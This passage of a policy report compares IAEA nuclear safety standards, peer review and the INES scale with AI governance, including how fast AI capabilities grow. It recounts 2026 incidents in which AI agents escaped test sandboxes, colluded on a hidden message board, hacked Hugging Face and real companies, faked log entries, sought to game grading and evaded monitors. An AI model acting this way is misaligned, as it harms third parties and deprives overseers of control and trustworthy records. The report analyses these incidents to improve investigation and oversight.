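In its long-term plan for the standards, the IAEA (2025) keeps the three tiers and expects the Fundamentals to remain stable. It is cautious about changing the upper tiers because states copy parts of them into national law. Each change can oblige dozens of parliaments and regulators to consider amending their own rules. Guides can change more freely because fewer laws depend on their wording.

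General wording also helps standards stay current. The plan calls for high-level technical requirements that cover as many kinds of reactor as possible, with design-specific details only where necessary. For example, a requirement that a reactor must have a reliable way to remove heat after shutdown applies to a plant from 1980 and to one from 2020, while the guide can describe details such as the pumps.

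But careful wording works only because the technology changes slowly. A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, so a fifteen-year-old guide still describes many of the plants reviewers visit. When staff proposed to fully revise the licensing guide, it was twelve years old and they still described it as proven. New reactor types strain even this system. In spring 2022 the IAEA proposed a new guide on how to demonstrate the safety of innovative reactor designs, partly because of growing interest in small modular reactors. The undated status list shows staff still working through governments' comments on it, three steps behind the licensing guide revision, which they had proposed at about the same time.

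The IAEA also declines to write a standard when it knows too little about a subject. Under the 2025 plan, a subject must reach a certain maturity before the agency writes a Safety Guide on it. Until then, the agency can publish a Safety Report, which is quicker to produce and has less authority. It has taken a similar approach to AI inside nuclear plants, and in 2025 it was preparing a technical document on the subject instead of a standard.

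### What changes in AI during one revision

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. The top score thus rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, less than half the time the IAEA needs for its quickest guide. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21% in Anthropic's table, so a rule based on a typical leading model would already have underestimated the best one.

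Hacking ability rose just as steeply. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the small, weakly defended computer network that the British AI Security Institute uses for tests. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, so the result doesn't show that they could do the same to any company. Even so, models went from first beating the easy network to beating the hard one in every completed run in eight months. If the IAEA had started a safety guide in April 2026, it would be due in August 2028 at the earliest.

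If a standard takes T months to write and a measured AI ability doubles every d months, the ability grows by a factor of roughly 2^(T/d) during that time. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The tasks are mostly software work, and METR defines their length as the time a skilled person needs, though the model may finish much faster. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

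In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for this estimate, and a slower doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. At 131 days, or about 4.3 months, the horizon would double about 6.5 times in the 28 months it takes to draft a guide, growing by a factor of about 91 (2^6.5). The table shows the same calculation for other drafting times and doubling times.

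| Time to write the standard | Doubling every 107 days | Every 131 days | Every 161 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 11 times | 6.9 times | 4.8 times | 3.6 times |
| 28 months | 250 times | 91 times | 39 times | 20 times |
| 40 months | 2,700 times | 630 times | 190 times | 74 times |

The formula also gives the time available for drafting. A drafting body that accepts a fourfold increase in task length while it writes has two doubling times, or about nine months. The Network's members published their principles for testing in February 2026 and their first guidance document in July. Task length would have grown by a factor of about 2.2 between the two.

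### How reliable the doubling time is

The table's longer rows are extrapolations, and METR's own tests could not confirm them. According to a notice added in May 2026 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few long tasks. A model whose time horizon grew 91-fold from 16 hours would handle tasks that take a person about 36 working weeks, and nobody has a set of tasks that long to test it on.

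METR's own test went out of date quickly. METR released an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026 but described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks (METR, 2026). As a test nears saturation, its results depend more on how analysts process them. When METR (2026) corrected one statistical mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Changing the task set had also shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

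The trend looks more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The possible bias from METR hiring stronger people for its harder tasks remains untested.

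A longer horizon also does not imply a proportional increase in ability, still less in danger. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that the difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but the "91 times" in the table does not mean 91 times more dangerous.

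Critics disagree about whether AI progress is slower or faster outside METR's test than on it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real research tasks inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. METR would probably accept part of this, since it warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that models do worse when people judge the whole result.

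However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. That estimate uses a different index, but if the doubling time for task length also halved, the growth factor over 28 months would be squared, rising from 91 to more than 8,000.

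The case for faster standards holds even if Naam is right and the ability that matters doubles only once a year. That ability would still grow fivefold in the time the IAEA took to produce its quickest guide, so a test or threshold set at the start would be poorly suited to the models on sale at the end.

### Ways to keep an AI standard up to date

Much of a safety standard doesn't go out of date this quickly. Rules about who can stop a release, whether staff can report problems and how long to keep test records would be as useful for next year's models as for this year's. The tests, the thresholds and the list of required protections go out of date faster. An obvious remedy is to put these in an annex that a smaller group can change quickly, and to leave the principles unchanged.

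The United States has done something similar with its voluntary standards. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage risks. In July 2024 it added a profile, a companion document that applies the framework to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The framework itself didn't have to change, so organisations that already used it could keep their procedures. But the profile appeared eighteen months after the framework, and on METR's trend the length of tasks that AI can complete grew about eighteenfold in that time. An annex saves time only if the body that writes it has the staff and authority to act quickly. A framework general enough to last also gives little guidance on its own, so a company can "measure" risk with a test that its model is certain to pass.

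Expiry dates force authors to revisit a text. International standards normally have a looser schedule. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that ISO, the main international standards organisation, typically revises its standards every five years, although a committee can start earlier. Five years is far too long to leave an AI test unrevised. Without a deadline, a revision may come only after an accident, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face break-in.

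If METR's trend continued, a six-month expiry would limit growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to between two and three times. But a test could expire before anyone agreed on a new one, leaving no test in force, and a company that disliked the old test would have a reason to drag out the talks. The old test could stay in force as a minimum until its replacement is ready, but companies could then keep advertising that they had passed it, so the published result should say that the test has expired. Short deadlines also favour the institutes with the most staff. Kenya or Canada might end up approving Britain's draft because they had no time to write an alternative.

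Another approach is to start a revision when models reach a certain ability. The IAEA's 2025 plan moves in this direction, since decisions to revise are supposed to depend on safety significance or the pace of developments, not on a document's age. Some AI companies have built triggers into their frameworks. In the first version of its framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level of dangerous capability and its tests before training a model at the current level. OpenAI's thresholds trigger stronger protections instead of a revision. The company paused some work over Astra's hacking ability less than a year and a half after publishing those thresholds.

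A trigger for revising a standard is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. If measurements can be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, as ErnestScribbler's result suggests, a model with a measured horizon of 16 hours might really have one of 7 hours or 37. Starting a revision at exactly 16 hours would therefore be risky. It is better to set the trigger well below the level that causes concern and to use more than one test. The trigger for replacing a test could be simpler, with work starting when the best model passes most of it. Under that rule, METR would have had to begin replacing its January 2026 tasks almost at once, which is expensive because it hires professionals to attempt most of its tasks. Any trigger also fails if only the developer's own staff know the score.

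A standard can also require a safety argument instead of naming specific tests. The developer must explain, with evidence, why a model is acceptably safe, and choose the tests that support the explanation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes such arguments for training runs. The standard would not need rewriting when a test became too easy, because an argument that relied on that test would be weak. This approach suits new technology and is similar to what the IAEA wants from the designers of unusual reactors.

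This remedy moves the difficulty from the people who write the standard to the reviewers, who must be skilled enough to notice what the argument leaves out, even though the developer knows more about the model than anyone else. METR managed this when it asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about one argument, but few organisations could do the same for every major release. Safety arguments are also hard to compare. An institute that wants to know which of two models is better at hacking still needs to run the same test on both, so a shared test should remain alongside the argument.

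Governments can delegate the whole job to technical bodies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates three groups on speed, legitimacy and expertise. The countries that signed the Seoul declaration in 2024 rate high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group open to all countries, like the ISO committee on AI, rates high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. A group that includes both China and the United States is in the middle on speed and legitimacy. These ratings are judgements, and they date from before the United States narrowed its part in the Network, but the trade-off between speed and legitimacy is real. The IAEA's consultation makes its standards more legitimate but also slower to produce.

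Delegating standards to outside bodies doesn't guarantee speed either. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards for the EU's AI law by the end of April 2025, and they missed the deadline. They were late because, like the IAEA, they work by consensus among national delegations. Many of their experts usually come from industry, which brings in practical knowledge but also gives companies influence over rules for their own products. ISO sells most of its standards, so the public and poorer governments may have to pay to read a rule that affects them.

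### Who controls the annex

All of these remedies shift power towards whoever writes the details. A standard might fix the principle that a company must add strong protections before it releases a model able to break into a business's computers, and name the test in an annex. If the annex named the British institute's small network, the principle would have applied to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but if it named the hardest network, the same principle would not have applied until GPT-6 Astra. Ministers could sign the principle in public without knowing that they had left the main decision to the people choosing the network.

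The IAEA limits this problem by sending its guides through the same committees and 120-day consultation as its requirements, skipping only the Board. Governments therefore keep a say over the details, but the process takes about two and a half years. Under most company frameworks, by contrast, one company writes the principles, the thresholds and the tests, and can change all three. OpenAI's framework is unusual only in stating that the company may adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release. The EU's code of practice for developers has a public authority behind it, because the European Commission has to judge whether the code is adequate.

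An international AI standard could allow quick changes to technical details without governments giving up control of them. The simplest safeguard is to make the standard easier to tighten than to loosen. A group of AI safety institutes could replace a test with a harder one, or lower the threshold at which protections start, within weeks. To drop a test or raise a threshold, they would need approval from the governments that agreed on the principles. Companies would object that harder tests can also be wrong, and they would sometimes be right, so the institutes should publish their reasons and review each emergency change after a few months.

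Governments could keep a veto without holding a meeting for every change. The IAEA already does something similar on a small scale. When the edited version of a standard is late, the Commission can endorse the unedited text and later approve the final wording by tacit procedure, in which silence counts as consent. For an AI annex, governments might have 30 days to object to a new test, which would take effect if none did. Small countries would need help to use this veto, because a government without specialists can't judge a hacking test in 30 days. The institute proposing the change should have to explain in plain language which models the old test would have flagged and which the new one would.

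Reviewers can also help keep the annex up to date. The IAEA's 2025 plan calls for staff to collect the themes that come up in peer review missions and use them when revising the standards. Embedded assessors at AI companies could supply the same kind of evidence much faster, for instance by reporting that engineers had found a way to pass a test without making the model safer. Their contracts would have to allow this, because an assessor who may publish only an agreed summary cannot warn the people revising the standard that one of its tests has stopped working.

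## What investigators could examine after AI agents escaped tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve secret data. OpenAI had turned off the usual protections against hacking to measure the models' full ability. ExploitGym's authors estimate that the intended flaw offers no way into 30% to 40% of the target programs, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

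OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The purpose they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring worked. The agents assumed that a grader would read their logs and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI was not running such a check, so a shortcut they had found within hours would have earned full marks.

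OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. It noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and told the public on 21 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September it disclosed a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude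 Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the systems were real.

On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute also reported an incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

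### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two American AI safety organisations, to examine the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 July they agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question on whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. It also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

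Two METR staff and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They published their report on 26 August. At first they had the logs of about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300 logs. The logs included the agents' raw chains of thought. The investigators also had a copy of the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

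METR tested whether the logs were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. It estimated that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the messages, but parts of many logs were missing, so it had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that IAEA safeguards inspectors also check whether a state's declarations are correct and complete.

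It was harder to establish whether the record was correct. Agents had faked entries in at least 96 logs, or about 7% of the set. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, but it might have missed more skilful ones. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the record much, but could not rule it out.

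Two other limits affected what METR could learn. It could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Many logs also ran to millions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its summaries sometimes omitted that an action was plainly deceptive, and METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was dishonest.

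### The questions OpenAI left out

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded earlier events in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. A nuclear review team would have started with several of these subjects, because they concern how people run the facility.

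OpenAI's report describes several incidents that such a team could have found. On 26 May, staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the software service, and the next day staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff closed the flaws they knew about, hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

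Without knowing much about AI, an experienced plant manager could ask who received each warning, who had the authority to stop the test, and what they needed to see before using it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI hired advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, but METR did not see the report before publication, and no independent reviewer has published an assessment of these decisions.

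OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 direct extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR said, as it had in its earlier risk report, that it had marked every cut that mattered to its conclusions.

METR also made the unusual admission that its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction were influenced by knowing that a difficult investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission is direct evidence that the need for a future invitation can affect what an invited reviewer writes. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI's terms rather than METR and wanted companies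 to give investigators the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

Unlike METR, Anthropic had working copies of the models it was investigating. Its staff could return a model to a chosen point in its log, change what it saw there, and run it again. In one experiment, they reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three steps had passed since the reminder. A nuclear team can replay an accident on a training simulator, but it cannot return the same operators to that moment with no memory of what followed.

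The staff also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way that justified continuing, and that it had been reckless in pursuing its task.

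This differed from Anthropic's first account in July, which described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's statements alone. The same caution applies to METR's findings on motive, which depend heavily on what the agents wrote. Anthropic also found that some of its new automatic monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

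Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It missed a batch of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while collecting logs for METR. The fourth incident was in that batch. The company then scanned about 481 million logs, sent 9.2 million of them for a closer look, and found no other case as serious. Preparing for an outside reviewer therefore exposed a problem before the review began, which is also the purpose of the self-assessment before an OSART mission.

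Still, Anthropic chose its own questions and used AI models to grade most of the results. Outsiders can check part of its work because it published the full Mythos 5 log. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The first term is eight weeks, METR may see logs from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with METR. These conditions are much better than those METR had at OpenAI.

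### What takes the place of the plant

An OSART team can check maintenance records against what it observes of the plant and its shifts at work. METR visited OpenAI's offices for access to data and staff, but there was no damaged equipment to inspect. The table lists evidence that could replace a site visit.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Can someone alter it? | Could a foreign reviewer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
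| Training and test logs | The developer, and sometimes the company that built the test | Yes; agents faked entries in some of the logs METR read | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Model copies | The developer | Yes; it can retrain, lock or delete them | Yes, if the developer agrees and export controls allow it |
| Containment settings, which separate tests from other systems | The developer or its test partner | Yes, and repairs can overwrite them | Only if the developer or partner shows them |
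| Access controls, such as logins and permissions | The developer's security staff | Yes; an intruder with administrator rights can change them too | Probably only in part, since details could help attackers |
| Staff interviews | The staff themselves | Memories fade, and managers can influence the answers | Yes, if the developer lifts its confidentiality rules |
| Computing records, showing which jobs ran on which machines | The developer and any cloud company it uses | Less easily when two companies hold copies | Rarely, since cloud companies also protect customers' secrets |

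Foreign institutes already get access to models, as UK AISI does when it tests American ones. A company's internal logs are more sensitive because they can reveal how it trains its models. OpenAI cut several figures from METR's report for that reason.

Reviewers can learn more from an agent's log than from a maintenance record, since the log may contain every action the agent took and the reasoning before it. However, digital evidence can disappear during ordinary repairs. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the compromised software service with a fresh one, which cleared the messages that agents had left there. It kept the old service's storage, but METR saw only one agent's log from before the change. Developers could agree to preserve the logs, the settings and a locked copy of the model as soon as they confirm that an alarm is real. An investigator should then be able to run the locked copy under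 supervision. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation.

Many of the agents leading the attack stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that something outside the agents shut them down, but does not know what. Computing records listing each job's start and stop times would probably show whether a person, a spending limit or a fault ended them.

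Containment is the easiest of these subjects for a visiting team to check. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. A reviewer could ask staff to try to open an outside website from a test computer, much as a reviewer at a nuclear plant checks that a valve is in the position shown on the drawing. This check would probably have exposed the fault in Irregular's setup. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents used a previously unknown flaw in a service they had permission to use. A reviewer there would have needed to ask what else that service could reach and why so many test jobs shared one login. An invitation to review a developer should also cover its contractors, since the faulty environments at Anthropic belonged to one.

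### Data centres and copied models

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a more basic objection to borrowing from the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Inspectors also do not need to be as capable as a centrifuge's builders to count it, whereas testing an AI system's abilities may require comparable abilities. METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol gives this point some support.

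The objection applies mainly to safeguards, where inspectors need measurements that a dishonest state cannot explain away. It is less damaging to safety review, which even at nuclear plants has always dealt with things no instrument measures, such as supervision, training and willingness to report mistakes.

A common reply is that AI training is quite tangible. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that training the largest models takes huge, expensive and visible data centres, so governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three firms, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He estimates that a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. *Toward a Global Regime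 for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the IAEA's site visits, cameras, satellite images and nuclear material accounting as a model for monitoring AI computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, some of which need little or no access to the suspected country.

Belfield acknowledges that his argument weakens if better algorithms reduce the computing power that training requires, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites. Even if his assumptions hold, they mainly concern building a model, not what happens to it afterwards. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, whereas stealing uranium reduces the plant's stock. Running one copy also takes far less hardware than training the model did.

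The 2026 incidents happened while companies were testing models on computers they had not hidden. Satellite images would have shown an operating data centre, and an inventory would have found no chips missing. Monitoring data centres could help governments find a secret training project, but it would not have revealed that agents at OpenAI were passing messages to one another.

### Models without an operator

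Review becomes harder still when a developer releases an open-weight model, because people can change and run their own copies. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Free software can run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no provider monitors their use. Users can also remove a model's protections cheaply. In one experiment Gomes cites, ten harmful training examples costing less than 20 cents were enough to undermine them. Rules based on the computing power used in training don't cover such changes, because the changes require almost none.

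A utility that buys a reactor from its designer holds the licence and is responsible for the plant. Nobody takes on that role when thousands of people download a model. There are no central logs, no common containment settings and no staff to interview, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A review team could not tell which of these users to visit, and most of them would have no reason to invite it.

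Reviewers can still examine a developer's decision to release an open-weight model. They could ask whether the developer tested the model with its protections removed, who approved publication, and what test result would have prevented it. They can also test the published model without anyone's permission, although a bad result would come too late to keep the model private. Cloud companies that host open-weight models could invite reviews of how they detect misuse, but these reviews would not cover people who run the models on their own machines.

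Gomes thinks strict limits on access may push users towards places with even less oversight. He prefers to build controls into AI chips, which could check and record what they run, within an international system with a role like the IAEA's. Such controls might reach users whom no review team could find. But they would restrict the hardware and have to apply to everyone, so they are a form of regulation rather than soft review.

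### Which IAEA verification tools suit voluntary review

Even tools designed for safeguards can help a voluntary reviewer check a company's account. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, matches 24 tools of the IAEA's safeguards department with possible AI versions and judges each by its technical difficulty, the cooperation it needs, who would support it, and how soon it could start. IAEA analysts compare three streams of information, which are what states report, what inspectors collect, and what the agency learns from other sources, so a false statement in one stream may conflict with another.

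She discusses three of the tools in detail and rates a database of public information highest. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries. An AI version could cover model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could start it without permission from any government or company. It would suit voluntary review well, because a team could study the database before a visit and arrive with better questions. METR did something similar when it compared OpenAI's logs with Hugging Face's published timeline. Both showed that the agents lost access on 13 July.

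Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible because it depends on companies' willingness. Under the IAEA scheme, states add information they have no duty to provide, such as extra trade data, and may report more often than the rules require. AI developers could similarly publish incident reports, the results of attacks they commission on their own models, and the names of outside auditors. Voluntary reporting is the closest of the three to soft review, and the OpenAI and Anthropic reports already contain some of this information.

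Voluntary reports are a weak defence against deliberate secrecy. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under a convention that relied on states' own statements and had no formal inspections. Defectors eventually exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed method of checking compliance because of concerns about proprietary information, a reason AI companies also give for withholding data. A reviewer should therefore look for records that the company does not control, and after a break-in the obvious place to start is with the victim's.

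The third tool is an inventory. Nuclear facilities must list all their nuclear material by type, quantity and location. Krawec's AI version is a confidential list of the chips, memory and other hardware in a data centre. She rates it the least feasible because it needs an international body with the power to demand the list. It would also do little for a safety review, since the number of chips does not show whether staff respond to alarms. A voluntary list of test environments would be more useful. It could name the models in each one, the outside company that built it, and every connection to the internet or to other internal systems. A visiting team could pick a few entries and check them. Anthropic could also have used such a list in July, when its first search missed runs that had internet access.

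## The nuclear event scale and the lack of agreed AI hazard levels

Investigators described in detail what AI agents did in the 2026 break-ins, but they had no agreed way to say how serious the events were. Nuclear officials have had one since 1990. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events from 0 to 7 so that non-experts can tell a minor fault from a disaster. AI companies and governments use several yardsticks that measure different things, and it is unclear how much international review can achieve before they agree on one.

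### How INES rates an event

Nuclear accidents in the 1980s, above all Chernobyl, attracted journalists from around the world, and governments needed a consistent way to explain the accidents. International experts developed INES for the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, drawing on existing national scales from France and Japan, according to the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). They intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it, much like earthquake scales.

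| Level | IAEA's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | A deviation with no safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor fault in safety equipment, with plenty of protection left |
| 2 | Incident | A member of the public receives a dose above 10 millisieverts |
| 3 | Serious incident | Fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain, 1989 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999, where radiation killed two workers |
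| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, 2011 |

Raters consider three criteria and assign the highest level that any of them gives. The first is the effect on people and the environment. For Levels 4 to 7, raters measure how much radioactive material escaped, converted to an equivalent amount of iodine-131, a substance that reactors release in accidents. Hundreds of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) point to Level 5, and several tens of thousands to Level 7. The experts chose this measure over the doses people received because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a terrible accident. For lesser events, raters use the doses and the number of people exposed.

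The second criterion covers barriers and controls inside a large facility. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 under this criterion because much of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation reached the public.

The third criterion is defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection between a fault and an accident. It covers events that harm nobody but leave fewer layers working. Raters judge how bad the accident would have been if every layer had failed, and how many layers remained. They can add a level if one cause disabled several layers, or if poor procedures or a weak safety culture contributed. Since no accident has happened in these cases, the rating can't go above Level 3, and it can reach Level 3 only if the failure of every layer could have led to an accident at Level 5 or worse.

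Each country rates its own events. A national officer sends the rating to the other participating countries, if possible within 24 hours, when an event reaches Level 2 or attracts international interest. The rating may be provisional. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident Level 4, then Level 5, and a month after the tsunami Level 7. In the United States, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) propose a level, usually within 48 hours of deciding that they can share the report, and a senior official approves it, according to NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026). The NRC doesn't require operators to use the scale.

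The IAEA built INES for public communication. It tells countries not to use the scale to decide on emergency measures, to define what operators must report, or to compare the safety of plants, companies or countries. The scale also does not cover military activities or deliberate attacks. Even for this limited purpose, raters have needed help to be consistent. In 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 states reviewed a draft manual that the IAEA had revised in light of Fukushima. The meeting's chair expected the new manual to make ratings more consistent. In January 2026, the NRC was still instructing its staff to use the 2008 edition.

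### Where nuclear experts disagree about dose

Nuclear reviewers share a unit, the sievert, as well as a scale. The sievert measures a radiation dose by its likely effect on health. One sievert equals 100 rem, the unit used in the IAEA's 1960 inspection rules. International standards limit a worker's dose to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years. Two reviewers who compare the same plant records with that limit should reach the same answer.

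Experts disagree about the effects of small radiation doses. Studies show fairly clearly that cancer becomes more common as doses rise above about 100 millisieverts. Below that, any increase is hard to detect because it is small compared with the ordinary cancer rate. Most regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. The French academies of sciences and medicine argued in 2005 that the model overstates the risk of very low doses, but the US National Academies supported it in a 2006 report. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the model.

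If an accident gives 100,000 people 10 millisieverts each, the usual estimate of 5% fatal cancer risk per sievert implies a 0.05% risk per person, or about 50 deaths. If doses below 100 millisieverts are harmless, there would be none. Two experts could therefore accept every meter reading and still disagree about whether the accident killed anyone. Because of this uncertainty, the international commission that publishes the 5% figure advises against using it this way for very small doses.

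Nuclear reviewers can work despite this dispute because they agree on the measurements and the legal limit, whereas AI testers often can't agree even on the measurements.

### The 1986 duty to notify

Governments agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents four years before they had INES. On 21 May 1986, less than a month after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's Board decided to have government experts draft a treaty, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September.

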